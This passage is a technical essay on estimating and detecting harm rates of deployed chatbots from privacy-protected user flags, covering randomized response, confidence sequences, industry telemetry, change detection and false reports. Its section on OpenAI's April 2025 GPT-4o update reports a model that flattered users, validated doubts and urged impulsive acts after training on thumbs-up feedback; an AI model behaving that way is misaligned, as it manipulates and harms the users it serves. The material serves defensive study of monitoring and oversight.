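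Another of these studies, *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), applied anytime-valid tests to 137,154 posts on a Reddit forum, comparing how often a topic came up with its earlier frequency. The tests could have detected a rise in posts about emotional engagement with ChatGPT by October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the issue. But people post about what seems new or upsetting to them, so the number of posts is a poor guide to how many users are affected. In the week after GPT-5 replaced older models in August 2025, at least 30% of complaints about it involved emotional engagement, which accounted for less than 2% of ChatGPT's use.

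In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) propose a permanent system for the public to report problems with an AI model. As far as they know, no public system of this kind is in mainstream use. They describe reporting as "a fundamentally-flawed source of data", partly because people may not know about the system or may find reporting too much trouble.

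### Checking the flags

One of their suggestions, verifying a subset of the reports, can remove most of the uncertainty about f. Suppose an auditor reads 1,000 flagged conversations from the example and finds that about 48 were harmful. The share of true flags is then 4.8%, give or take 1.3 percentage points. Multiplying the upper limit, 6.1%, by the flag rate and dividing by the minimum s of 10% gives an upper bound on the harm rate of about 0.064%, compared with 1.05% without the audit.

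But randomization makes those 1,000 conversations hard to find. At ε = 2, fewer than 1% of yes reports come from flagged conversations, so an auditor who followed up on yes reports would have to open about 130,000 transcripts to find 1,000 flagged ones. The device could instead ask users who tap "harmful" whether they'd like to send the conversation to an auditor. Those who agree give up their privacy for that conversation, and their flags may differ from those of users who refuse.

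Some flags will also remain unresolved. In VAERS reports about a human papillomavirus vaccine, *Post-licensure safety surveillance of 9-valent human papillomavirus vaccine* found 42 possible cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, of which 28 had too little information or didn't meet the diagnostic criteria. Auditors of chatbot conversations would have no agreed criteria for many psychological harms and would know little about the user's life.

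Verifying flags doesn't reveal s, because it misses the harms that nobody flagged. To estimate s, the collector has to review conversations chosen some other way.

### Random prompts and audits with consent

The device could ask a random sample of users, at the end of a conversation, whether the model had harmed them. Users wouldn't need to know about a report button or feel strongly enough to look for it, but they could still ignore the question. If half of them answered and 0.05% of those said yes, the share of everyone asked who would say yes could be anywhere from 0.025% to 50.025%, unless the collector made assumptions about those who didn't answer. The question would also miss harms that users don't recognize and harmful responses from the model that they approve of.

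The collector could instead ask a random sample of users for permission to read a conversation, and have experts judge it. This audit would need far fewer conversations to estimate the harm rate directly than to correct the flag rate. Solving for h divides any error in f by roughly s, so at s = 10% the error becomes ten times as large. To estimate the harm rate in the example to within 0.025 percentage points, the collector would have to know f to within 0.0025 points, which would take about 6.1 million audited conversations. Experts could estimate the harm rate directly, to the same precision, from about 31,000.

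Estimating s also takes a lot of work, because harmful conversations are rare. An auditor needs about 140 harmful conversations to tell whether s is 5% or 15%, and would have to read around 280,000 randomly chosen conversations to find that many.

So if users will consent to an audit, it measures the harm rate better than the flags do, and the flags are mainly useful for noticing changes between audits. But users with the most sensitive conversations may refuse an audit, just as they may switch off a monitor.

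### Planted test cases

When a classifier sets the flags, the collector can measure s and f by running the classifier on conversations whose correct labels it already knows. The collector can repeat this after every update without reducing users' privacy. A good classifier also has a much higher s than a button. The best system that Akpinar and colleagues tested found about three quarters of the cases a human annotator had marked. With s = 75% and f still at 0.1%, the flag rate in the example would be about 0.137%, and the upper bound on the harm rate would be 0.18%, less than four times the true rate.

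The test conversations have to resemble real ones, which is hardest to ensure for f. In the example, most flags come from the one in 1,000 harmless conversations that is flagged by mistake, and a small difference between test conversations and real use could easily double or halve that rate.

Planting cases is harder with human users, because a developer shouldn't give people dangerous advice to see whether they complain. Paid testers could agree to receive it, but they would know that something harmful might be coming and would probably flag more of it than ordinary users would. Their s would be too high, so a harm rate estimated from it would be too low.

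### Comparisons with a known answer

Vaccine researchers also use *negative controls* to correct for problems they can't measure directly. Schuemie and colleagues chose 93 conditions that the 2009 swine flu vaccine could not plausibly cause, including a bruised toe, and estimated the vaccine's apparent effect on each. The true effects should all have been zero, so the spread of the estimates showed how large the method's errors could be. The researchers then adjusted their sequential test to allow for errors of that size. In their data, this adjustment mattered more than the adjustment for repeated looks at the data.

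The errors also depended heavily on the comparison. Comparing the same people at different times produced small errors, while comparing vaccinated people with patients from the previous year produced apparent effects that varied widely and tended to be too high.

A collector monitoring a chatbot could do something similar with complaints that a model update can't affect, such as those about billing. If these often rise by 20% after an update, a 20% rise in harm flags is weak evidence that the model has become worse. The method assumes that harm flags have the same kinds of error as the controls, which Schuemie and colleagues admit is "a leap of faith". It also helps only with comparisons, because billing complaints can't be used to estimate how many harms go unflagged.

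For comparing two versions of a model, random assignment is better still. If users don't know which version they have, and s and f are the same for both, the difference in flag rates is

μ_B − μ_A = (s − f)(h_B − h_A).

If s is larger than f, the version with more flags does more harm. Because s − f can't exceed one, the difference in harm rates is at least as large as the difference in flag rates. The collector can therefore calculate a valid lower bound on the extra harm from randomized reports without knowing s or f.

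The assumption that s and f stay the same is the weak point, because an update can change both the answers and how people react to them. If version B did twice as much harm as version A but was so agreeable that users flagged only 4% of its harmful conversations instead of 10%, it would receive fewer flags.

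## Repeated reports from one device in Google, Apple and Microsoft telemetry

The sample sizes so far assume that each report comes from a different user. A monitor that runs for a year would receive reports from the same devices every week, which weakens each user's privacy and can make the confidence bounds wrong. Google, Apple and Microsoft faced the privacy problem when they used randomized response for telemetry, the usage data that software routinely sends to its maker.

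### How privacy loss adds up

If a device sends a report every week with fresh noise at ε = 2, its total ε adds up to 104 over a year of 52 reports, which provides no meaningful privacy guarantee. The coin flips are independent, so the reports' likelihood ratios, each at most e², multiply to as much as e^104.

The full loss of 104 applies when the collector compares two histories that differ in every week. If a user has something to flag in only one week, the reports still hide that week at ε = 2. Users with persistent problems get much less protection. Suppose one user in 1,000 has something to flag every week and the others never do. After eight weeks, a user with a persistent problem has typically sent seven yeses and one no, and the collector can be more than 99% sure that the user has one.

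*Local Differential Privacy for Evolving Data* (Joseph, Ullman and colleagues, 2018) notes that the privacy loss from repeated collection grows only as the square root of the number of reports, if the accounting allows a tiny chance that the privacy guarantee fails. This helps when each ε is small. It doesn't help at ε = 2, because even the average loss for a user who flags all 52 weeks is about 79.

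### Google's stored answers

*RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) describes a system that Google built for its Chrome browser. The device randomizes its true value once, stores the noisy result and bases every later report about that value on it. The collector can learn only the stored result, however many reports it receives. If a device randomized its answer to a yes-or-no question at ε = 2 and stored the result, its total privacy loss would stay at 2 as long as the true answer didn't change.

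RAPPOR also adds fresh noise to the stored answer before each report. Chrome turned each homepage address into a string of 128 bits, and a device that sent the same noisy string every day would have been easy to track. With both layers of noise, a single report had an ε of about 0.53. The total privacy loss was about 2.0 under the formula in Erlingsson and colleagues, no matter how often the browser reported the same homepage.

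About 14 million Chrome users who had opted in sent reports each day. Google wanted to know which homepages malicious software was setting without permission, and found 31 unexpected homepages. It could detect a homepage only if at least 0.1% of respondents, or roughly 14,000 people, had it.

The protection weakens if the true value keeps changing, because each new value needs a new stored answer. It also weakens for people with several devices. Someone with a phone, a tablet and a laptop would have three stored answers to the same question, for a total ε of 6.

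Google has since dropped RAPPOR from Chrome. In July 2018 a developer removed it from two measurements because another system had replaced it (Kochi, 2018, *Remove RAPPOR stat collecting code*). The rest of the code was gone by February, apparently in 2021, according to a forum post, *Differential privacy code removed from Chromium*.

### What a changed answer reveals

Microsoft used stored answers for a number that changes constantly. *Collecting Telemetry Data Privately* (Ding, Kulkarni and Yekhanin, 2017) describes how Windows 10 devices report the number of seconds their users spend in each app. Every six hours, a device sends a yes-or-no bit for each app, and a yes is more likely the longer the user spent in that app. Waudby-Smith and colleagues point out that this one-bit scheme is a special case of their randomizer, so their methods also cover a single round of Microsoft's data.

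App use varies slightly from day to day, so storing a new answer for every new number of seconds would give little protection. Each device therefore rounds its total to one of a few widely spaced values and stores one answer for each value. Devices choose their rounding cut-offs at random, so some round up where others round down, and the errors cancel on average.

Ding and colleagues acknowledge that storing answers violates differential privacy. If a device's report changes between days, the collector knows for certain that the user's behaviour changed, and therefore that the user opened the app on at least one of those days. To hide exactly when the behaviour changed, the device flips each stored answer with probability 0.2 before sending it. A single round then has an ε of 0.686 for one app and 1.672 for all apps together. With fresh noise in every round, the privacy losses would add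 up to more than 2,400 in a year.

The long-term guarantee is weaker because it makes users hard to distinguish only from others whose app use changed on the same days. In 31 days of data from three million users, more than two million had a pattern that never changed. But between 1% and 5% of users had a pattern shared with at most one other person. Joseph and colleagues object that this kind of privacy depends on how other people behave and may not protect someone with unusual habits.

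Harm flags would be even less protected than app use. A device would store one answer for unflagged weeks and another for flagged weeks, and at ε = 2 the two would differ on 79% of devices. Such a device might send "no" for months, "yes" once, and then "no" again. Since flags are rare, the collector could safely assume that the week that differed was the flagged one.

Even if the collector knew both stored answers, Microsoft's extra flips would limit how much one week's report could change the odds of a flag to a factor of at most four, equivalent to an ε of about 1.4. However, the flips would make Theorem 9's half-width about two thirds larger for the same number of reports.

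### Apple's daily limits

Apple adds fresh noise to each record and limits how many records a device can send per day. It didn't initially publish those limits, so Tang, Korolova and colleagues reverse-engineered the software to find them (*Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, 2017). Each record had an ε of 1 or 2, but the settings allowed a total ε of 16 a day across the four uses Apple had announced. Unused allowance carried over and there was no lifetime limit, so the total could reach 5,840 over a year.

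One of the four uses didn't seem to be active on Macs, so the actual maximum privacy loss there was 6 a day, compared with 14 on iPhones. Tang and colleagues also found, from reports sent by a test version of iOS 11, that the permitted daily loss had risen by at least 29, a change Apple could make without telling anyone.

Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale* describes another protection. The records contain no device identifiers, and the server discards IP addresses and any links between records. Apple then can't tell whether two records came from the same person, so it can't combine a user's reports to cancel out the noise. According to Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview*, the company keeps the data for at most 18 months.

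This may work well in practice, but users again have to trust the collector, because they can't check that Apple's server discards the links. Without identifiers, the collector also can't group reports by device, so the device itself has to enforce any limit on the number of reports.

It is less clear whether Apple's and Microsoft's systems still run in 2026. In *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, Ted describes both in the present tense and gives daily ε values between 2 and 16 for Apple's various uses. After Apple held a workshop in March 2025, 9to5Mac called differential privacy the company's preferred way to protect data it handles on servers. Neither source confirms that the original systems still run with the same settings.

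### How stored noise breaks the confidence sequence

Storing an answer limits the privacy loss from a persistent flag, but it makes a device's reports depend on one another. If a device repeats its stored answer, its first report predicts all the others. The proof of Theorem 9 requires that earlier reports not affect the chance that a later report is a yes.

In the gambling game, suppose the coins happen to produce slightly too many yeses in the first week, and a gambler who bet on yeses makes 6%. With fresh noise, that luck would not carry over to the second week, but with stored noise and flags that rarely change, the same excess recurs and the gambler makes about 6% every week. After 52 weeks, one dollar has become about 21 dollars, and the collector wrongly rules out the true flag rate.

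If a million devices report weekly for a year at ε = 2 with stored noise, an analyst who treats the 52 million reports as independent and tunes Theorem 9 for that number would claim a half-width of about 0.028 percentage points. But the noise from a million stored answers has a standard deviation of about 0.043 points, and repeating the answers doesn't reduce it, so the interval would miss the true rate about half the time. After a second year, the interval would be narrower and would miss almost two thirds of the time.

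Adding fresh noise to the stored answers, as Google and Microsoft did, doesn't solve the problem. With Microsoft's flip probability of 0.2, the analyst would report an interval with a half-width of about 0.046 points, but it would miss the true rate about 30% of the time.

With fresh noise alone, the narrow interval is valid for the realized rate even if the same people flag something every week, because Theorem 9 holds for any fixed list of flags. An interval for the population rate would also have to account for each person's flags being related to one another, though for rare flags this matters much less than the noise. Flags that are related across different users are a separate problem. The drawback of fresh noise is the total ε of 104.

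### Valid designs for repeated reports

A collector that keeps stored noise can count each device once by averaging all of that device's reports so far into one number between 0 and 1. These numbers are independent across devices and have the right mean, so Hoeffding's interval applies with a sample size of one million, not 52 million.

To check the results every week, the collector can give week w an error risk of 5%/(w(w + 1)). These risks add up to 5% over an unlimited number of weeks. In week 52, the confidence interval's half-width is 0.32 percentage points. The design solves the statistical problem, but a change in a device's answer can still reveal a flag.

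A better design for rare flags is to have each device report only once a year, in a week chosen at random beforehand. About 19,000 devices then report each week, with fresh noise, and each has a total ε of 2 for the year. After a year, Theorem 9 gives a half-width of 0.20 points for the flag rate among the reported weeks. If the flag rate is 0.1%, choosing the weeks at random adds only about 0.003 points of error. The main drawback is that any single week's estimate is very imprecise, with an ordinary 95% half-width of about 0.60 points.

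The collector could instead draw a new random subset of one in 52 devices each week. This would give about the same number of reports, but nearly 2% of all devices would, by chance, report at least four times in the year, for a total ε of 8 or more, unless the software prevented it.

The collector can balance privacy against precision by capping the number of reports from each device. If every device reports in four random weeks at ε = 2, its total ε is 8 and the half-width falls to 0.10 points. Google also uses a cap when it collects new words from its Gboard keyboard. According to Ted, each word has a local ε of 10 and each user contributes at most 60 words in 60 days. These can add up to a total ε of 600, so Google also relies on combining users' data in a way that hides who sent what.

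Spreading a small ε over many reports works badly. If a device divided a yearly ε of 2 equally among 52 reports, each report would be almost pure noise.

The table compares these designs for a million devices over one year.

| Design | Total ε per device | Half-width after a year (percentage points) | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly reports, fresh noise at ε = 2 | 104 | 0.028 | Yes, for the realized rate |
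| Weekly reports, stored noise, all counted as independent | 2 if the flag never changes | 0.028 claimed | No |
| Weekly reports, stored noise, each device counted once | 2 if the flag never changes | 0.32 | Yes |
| One random week | 2 | 0.20 | Yes |
| Four random weeks | 8 | 0.10 | Yes |
| Weekly reports, fresh noise, ε divided by 52 | 2 | 1.09 | Yes |

The collector can also ask about a longer period. At the end of the year, each device could report whether its user had flagged anything in the past 12 months. If 0.1% of users flag something each week, and they are rarely the same people, about 5% will have done so at least once in the year. The half-width is still about 0.20 points, which is small compared with 5%. But the answer arrives only once a year, and it is the same whether a user flagged something in one week or in 50.

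### Tracking a rate that changes

These designs use up each device's allowance on a fixed schedule, even if the flag rate never changes. Joseph and colleagues propose updating the estimate only when devices detect a change. In each period, a device compares its recent average with its average at the time of the last update, then sends a randomized vote on whether the published estimate is out of date. The larger the difference, the more often it votes yes. If enough devices vote yes, they all send randomized estimates and the collector publishes a new figure.

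Each device's data can affect only a limited number of votes and estimates, after which the device sends pure noise. The total privacy loss therefore stays within ε however long the collection runs. Accuracy depends mainly on how often the underlying rate changes, and falls only slightly as the number of periods grows.

The method works poorly for rare harms because each device has to detect the change in its own data. In the simplest case, where all users have the same flag rate, an error of *a* requires at least about 1/*a*² observations per device in each period, ignoring logarithmic factors. Each user would need 10,000 conversations per period for an error of one percentage point, and four million for an error of 0.05 points. The method is better suited to things people do constantly, such as typing emojis.

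Updates are one likely cause of change in a chatbot, and the developer knows when it releases them, so the collector could reserve some devices' yearly reports for those times. If 500,000 devices that had not yet reported that year sent their reports in the week after an update, a new confidence sequence tuned for that number would have a half-width of about 0.28 points, and no device would exceed its yearly ε of 2. With a million devices, the collector could do this twice a year.

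## The April 2025 ChatGPT update and harms that strike many users at once

A single release can change every user's conversations on the same day, and users' flags are then no longer independent. One example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The company began releasing it on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

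OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, all with the same default personality.

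Training for the update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In a small test before the release, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought it felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' positive reactions.

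A monitor that relies on users pressing a "harmful" button might have missed this, since users can flag an agreeable model less often even when it does more harm. A classifier on the device would not depend on the user's approval, but someone would have had to build one for sycophancy beforehand, and OpenAI wasn't yet testing for sycophancy. Neither of OpenAI's accounts includes an estimate of how many conversations went wrong.

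With a suitable classifier, flags would have risen worldwide within about a day. Whether that rise invalidates the confidence bounds depends on which rate they are meant to cover.

### Why correlated users don't affect the realized rate

The realized rate among the monitored conversations is uncertain only because the devices flip coins, and those flips stay independent even if one update causes a million flags at once.

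To prove that the bounds still hold, take the reports one at a time. Consider the moment just before device i flips its coin, when all the earlier flags and reports and the current flag X_i are already settled. Since the coin is fresh,

P(Z_i = 1 | past, X_i) = rX_i + (1 − r)/2.

Let D_i be the report minus this probability. Given the past and the current flag, D_i has mean zero and takes one of two values that are exactly 1 apart. Hoeffding's inequality therefore gives

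E[exp(λD_i) | past, X_i] ≤ exp(λ²/8).

So a gambler with wealth exp(λ(D_1 + … + D_n) − nλ²/8) never has an advantage, whatever process produced the flags. The rest of the argument is the same as for Theorem 9: split the initial dollar among all values of λ and apply Ville's inequality. With probability at least 1 − α,

|μ̂_n − (X_1 + … + X_n)/n| < B_n for every n,

where B_n is the half-width from Theorem 9. The proof makes no assumption about how the flags are related. It does need a fresh coin for every report, so it fails for stored noise, and it treats coordinated false flags as real ones.

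In their Appendix B.2, Waudby-Smith and colleagues derive the same formula by the shorter route described earlier, which treats the whole list of flags as fixed before any coin is flipped. That route fails if the reports influence later flags. For example, the collector might withdraw an update after an unlucky run of yeses. Flags would then become rarer because of how the earlier coins landed, so the full list of flags would contain information about those coins. Given the list, the coins would no longer have their stated odds. Conditioning only on the past and the current flag avoids this problem, which matters because a monitor's main purpose is to prompt such withdrawals.

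Conditioning on the flag can also narrow the range. Once the flag is known, the chance of a yes is either (1 + r)/2 or (1 − r)/2. A sharper form of Hoeffding's inequality then replaces λ²/8 with λ²r/(4ε), which multiplies the half-width by √(2r/ε). For a million reports at ε = 2, the half-width falls from 0.199 to 0.174 percentage points. This improvement doesn't generally carry over to the population rate.

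The realized rate covers only the monitored conversations, but a collector who picks devices at random can extend the estimate to everyone who used the model in the same period. Sampling adds a variance of at most μ(1 − μ)/n, where μ is the actual flag rate among all those users. Correlation between users doesn't increase this variance, because the randomness comes from the choice of devices. The estimate can't be extended in this way from volunteers, because people who opt in to try new models may react to them differently from everyone else. This limitation would apply to the opt-in "alpha" phase that OpenAI, after the April episode, said it might add before some releases.

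### What correlation does to the population rate

The population rate also applies to conversations that haven't happened yet. Correlation does matter when estimating this rate, because 100 people affected by the same fault provide much less evidence about it than 100 people with unrelated problems.

Divide n conversations into clusters of m, such as the users of one app that has the model built in. Each flag has mean μ, two flags in the same cluster have correlation ρ, and different clusters are independent. Each flag has variance μ(1 − μ), and each pair within a cluster has covariance ρμ(1 − μ). The number of flags in one cluster then has variance

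mμ(1 − μ) + m(m − 1)ρμ(1 − μ) = mμ(1 − μ)[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Adding up the n/m clusters and dividing by n² gives the sampling variance of the average flag. The coins add (1/r² − 1)/4 per report, as before, because they are independent of the flags and of one another. The total is

Var(μ̂) = [(1/r² − 1)/4 + μ(1 − μ)(1 + (m − 1)ρ)] / n.

Suppose μ = 0.15%, m = 100 and ρ = 0.5, as could happen if a fault struck 0.3% of clusters and led to flags for half the people in each. With exact flags, the variance is 50.5 times what it would be if users were independent. With randomized reports at ε = 2, the sampling term grows by the same factor, from 0.0015 to 0.076, but the coin term stays at 0.181. The total variance therefore rises by only about 41%, and an ordinary confidence interval widens by about 19%.

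Privacy noise therefore increases the required sample size by a smaller factor when harms are correlated. To estimate this rate to within 0.05 points in a single planned look, an auditor with exact flags would need about 1.2 million of them, compared with 23,000 if users were independent. An auditor with randomized reports would need 3.9 million, compared with 2.8 million. The noise multiplies the sample size by about 3.4 with correlation and about 120 without it.

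Theorem 9's range is more likely to miss the population rate when clusters are larger. With m = 10,000 and the same kind of fault, a million reports cover only 100 clusters. The fault has a 74% chance of striking none of them, in which case the realized rate is zero. Otherwise the realized rate is at least 0.5%. At the millionth report, the range would miss the population rate of 0.15% about 35% of the time, though it would still contain the realized rate as guaranteed.

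In the extreme case, one cause affects everybody, so m = n and the formula gives a variance of about ρμ(1 − μ) however many reports arrive. Suppose one update in 20 is bad, and the flag rate is 1.1% under bad updates and 0.1% under the rest. The long-run average is then 0.15%. We could tell from a billion reports about one update which kind it was, but we would learn almost nothing about how often bad updates occur.

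For that question, the sample size is the number of updates. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Even if an auditor knew that exactly one of the five was bad, a standard 95% interval for the share of bad updates would run from 0.5% to 72%.

A collector deciding whether to withdraw the current update needs the realized rate, measured over the right period, and doesn't need to know that share.

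### A doubling that the running average hides

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) describes an alarm for models already in use. Before release, the developer calculates an upper confidence bound on the model's error rate. After release, a confidence sequence provides a lower bound on the average error rate so far. The alarm sounds if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the two bounds' chances of being wrong.

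The tolerance lets the monitor ignore harmless changes. In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network to read handwritten digits and then distorted the images. They set the tolerance at ten percentage points. The only distortion that consistently set off the alarm was moving and reshaping the digits, though this arguably looked the mildest to the human eye.

The method needs true labels for at least some model outputs. A harm monitor could instead use randomized reports and track the flag rate rather than the error rate. If 50 million reports at ε = 2 gave an estimated flag rate of 0.15% for an earlier version, Hoeffding's 97.5% upper bound would be about 0.175%. Adding a tolerance of 0.025 percentage points would set the alarm limit at 0.20%.

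Now let the new version receive a million reports a day, each from a different device. Its flag rate is 0.15% for 50 days and then doubles to 0.30%. On day t after the doubling, the running average is

0.15% + 0.15% × (t − 50)/t.

This is only 0.175% on day 60 and reaches 0.20% on day 75. The lower end of a 95% range takes longer. Even with Theorem 9 tuned for 50 million reports, it would typically rise above the limit only on day 95, about six weeks after the change.

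The delay also grows with the length of the quiet period. After a steady year instead of 50 days, the running average alone would need another six months to reach 0.20%. A collector could drop the fixed limit and look for two ranges in the sequence that don't overlap. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) shows that the delay of this method also grows, roughly as the square root of the quiet period when that period is long.

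If the doubling comes from an update, the collector can start a new sequence on the day of the release. The estimate is then about 0.30% from the start, and the alarm sounds once the half-width falls below 0.10 points. For Theorem 9 at its best tuning, the half-width is about 1.99/√n, so

n ≈ (1.99/0.0010)² ≈ 4 million reports.

The alarm typically comes on day 54, a delay of four days. OpenAI took about three days after starting the release to notice that the model was misbehaving. A service receiving ten million reports a day could detect this doubling in about ten hours, but only if its flags captured the problem.

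### When nobody knows the date

Many changes have no release date. For example, users may find a new way to use a model, or a developer may change a filter without telling the auditor. *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) proposes starting a new confidence sequence with every observation and keeping all the earlier ones running. If nothing has changed, every sequence should contain the true value. The detector signals a change when no value lies in all the sequences' current ranges or, if the acceptable values are known beforehand, when no acceptable value does.

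Howard and colleagues warn against combining ranges from different times in this way when estimating a running average, because the average moves and the combined range may become empty. A detector uses an empty range as its signal that the average has moved.

Because the detector keeps starting new sequences, a false alarm will eventually occur if each sequence carries the same risk. The usual measure is the *average run length*, the expected time until the first false alarm when nothing has changed. Shekhar and Ramdas prove that it is at least 1/α. A collector who treats each day's reports as one observation and starts a new 99.9% sequence every morning would go at least 1,000 days on average before the first false alarm.

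In the running example, the sequence that starts just after the doubling needs about 7.6 million reports to exceed the 0.20% limit. The alarm therefore typically comes on day 58, four days later than if the collector had known the date of the doubling. Using 95% sequences would remove those four days but reduce the guaranteed run length to 20 days.

| Design | Typical day of the alarm | Limit on false alarms |
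|---|---|---|
| One sequence from day 1 | 95 | At most a 7.5% chance, ever |
| New sequence at the update | 54 | At most a 7.5% chance for that update |
| New sequence every day | 58 | At least 1,000 days on average before the first |

(The first two limits include the 2.5% risk that the baseline bound is wrong. The third takes the 0.20% limit as given.)

These day counts assume that the estimates equal their expected values, and the guarantees about delay are much weaker. For the daily design, Shekhar and Ramdas's general theorem guarantees only that the average delay is at most about 96 days, and it assumes that the observations after the change are independent. The guarantee against false alarms doesn't require independence, so it holds for the realized rate even if users are correlated.

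The earlier detector needs independence because it also runs confidence sequences backwards, from the newest observation to the oldest. The proof for the realized rate works only forwards in time, since a later flag can depend on an earlier coin flip.

Part of the delay comes from not knowing the two flag rates. If the collector knew that the rate would rise from exactly 0.15% to exactly 0.30%, it could use CUSUM, a method Page published in 1954. At ε = 2, each yes would add about 0.0094 to a running score and each no would subtract about 0.0013, with the score never falling below zero. The score would tend to fall back towards zero before the change and rise by an average of about 0.000006 per report after it.

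Lorden showed in 1971 that when false alarms are rare, the shortest possible delay is roughly the logarithm of the average run length divided by this average rise. For a run length of a billion reports, or 1,000 days, the delay is

log(1,000,000,000)/0.0000061 ≈ 3.4 million reports.

With exact flags, the same calculation gives about 36,000 conversations. At a million conversations a day, collecting that many takes less than an hour, compared with about three and a half days for randomized reports.

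### Detectors designed for private data

Berrett and Yu (2021), in *Locally private online change point detection*, were, as far as they know, the first to study change detection with noise added on the device. Their main method tracks the relationship between two variables, but an appendix covers a simple average, which is the case that matters for flags. Each device adds Laplace noise to its value. After t reports, the collector considers every earlier point s at which a change might have occurred and calculates

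√(s(t − s)/t) × |average before s − average after s|.

The alarm sounds if the largest of these exceeds a threshold that rises slowly with t. The factor in front keeps differences based on only a few reports from triggering the alarm too easily.

Berrett and Yu prove that no method can do much better. When ε is at most 1, the shortest achievable delay is proportional to 1/ε², up to a logarithmic factor, so halving ε makes the delay about four times as long. The delay is also inversely proportional to the square of the change in the average, so a change half as large takes four times as long to detect.

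These results describe how the delay scales, but the constants can make detection unlikely. With ε = 2 and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the threshold in Berrett and Yu's theorem is at least 12.9 by day 60 of the running example. A doubling from 0.15% to 0.30% after 50 million reports can raise the detector's expected score to at most 10.6, however long the collector waits, so the detector would probably never raise an alarm. In the simulations for their main method, Berrett and Yu instead set thresholds by shuffling privatized data from before the change and measuring how large the scores became by chance. A collector with a baseline sample could do the same. The collector should also keep randomized response for yes-or-no flags, because at ε = 2 its variance is 0.181, compared with 0.5 for Laplace noise.

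Berrett and Yu assume independent observations in their theory and leave dependence over time as an open problem. They point out that dependence threatens privacy as well as accuracy, because if values were strongly related, each new report would reveal more about the earlier ones.

After an alarm, the collector will want to know when the change happened. Yadav, Cadir and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Private Parametric Methods for Change-Point Detection*, study this question for a completed series of independent observations, using randomized response among other methods. They prove that accuracy depends on the Chernoff information, a measure of how easily one can tell data before the change from data after it. In the running example, the Chernoff information is about 0.0000015 per randomized report, which corresponds to a dating error on the order of 650,000 reports. The collector could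 therefore probably place the doubling within a few days, which might be enough to connect it with a particular update.

Other detectors need a trusted party who holds the true flags. *Sequential Change Detection with Differential Privacy* (2025) covers the case where the distributions before and after the change are both known. In *Sequential Change Detection for Multiple Data Streams with Differential Privacy*, Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) look for a change that affects an unknown subset of data streams at the same time, such as an update that goes wrong only in certain languages. They calculate a CUSUM score for each stream, sum the scores and apply Laplace noise. The streams must be independent.

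### Adding a few expert judgements

All these detectors respond to flags, which can become more frequent even when the model hasn't changed. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few true labels with many machine-made ones. The method averages the machine labels, then subtracts their average error, which it estimates from the cases that have both kinds of label. The estimate is unbiased no matter how inaccurate the machine labels are, but better machine labels make it more precise.

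In their test with a language model, the researchers gave a small model a stream of questions and switched to harder ones at step 200. Each step supplied one question with a true label and 15 without. The running average of the error rate crossed the permitted limit at step 280. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 500, and the true labels alone raised it at about step 530. The extra labels therefore brought the alarm forward by about 30 steps, while the true labels alone took more than 300 steps after the switch. Most of that delay came from the running average and the width of the bound. When a stronger model, GPT-4.1, made the extra labels, the alarm came at step 450 on average.

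A harm monitor could apply the same idea to randomized flags from all devices and expert judgements of a random sample of conversations from consenting users. It would use the expert judgements to correct for missed harms and false flags without estimating each separately.

For rare harms, however, the flags would help little. In the earlier example, the harm rate is 0.05%, and the classifier finds 75% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, so most of its flags are false. Even with unlimited reports and the best possible weighting, these flags would reduce the number of expert judgements needed by only about 20%. If the flags instead came from a button that users tapped in 10% of harmful conversations, the reduction would be about 0.5%.

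A better classifier would help more, and it could also act before any report leaves the device. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use a monitor that stops a model partway through an answer or conversation when a safety score falls below a threshold. They set the threshold on labelled examples to limit the share of safe conversations that the monitor interrupts. The monitor caught nearly all the unsafe exchanges in one collection when it used a classifier trained for that collection. They also tested it with a general-purpose safety classifier on conversations in which testers had tried to provoke a model into harmful replies, and it caught fewer than 80% of the unsafe ones.

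## False reports and the manipulation result of Cheu, Smith and Ullman

The change detectors described above respond the same way to a harmful update and to people who send false reports on purpose. In the running example, the alarm for a doubled flag rate typically came after about four million reports. If the model hadn't changed, about 5,200 devices that always sent "yes" could have triggered the same alarm.

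A dishonest user can interfere at two points. They can lie about the flag, for example by tapping "harmful" after a harmless conversation, and let the device randomize that answer. They can also tamper with the report by running modified software that ignores the coin flip and sends whatever they like.

### What one dishonest device can do

Warner's formula counts each report Z as (Z − (1 − r)/2)/r flags, so an honest device with nothing to flag contributes zero on average. A device that always sends yes contributes

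(1 + r)/(2r) = e^ε/(e^ε − 1),

and one that always sends no contributes

−(1 − r)/(2r) = −1/(e^ε − 1).

The second number is negative because the collector subtracts the number of yeses it expects by chance. A device that never sends a yes therefore lowers the total, which cancels part of a real flag from another device.

| ε | An always-yes device adds | An always-no device subtracts | Share of always-no devices that would erase a 0.15% flag rate |
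|---|---|---|---|
| Exact flags | 1 | 0 | Only flagged users could do it |
| 8 | 1.0003 | 0.0003 | 82% |
| 4 | 1.02 | 0.02 | 7.4% |
| 2 | 1.16 | 0.16 | 0.95% |
| 1 | 1.58 | 0.58 | 0.26% |

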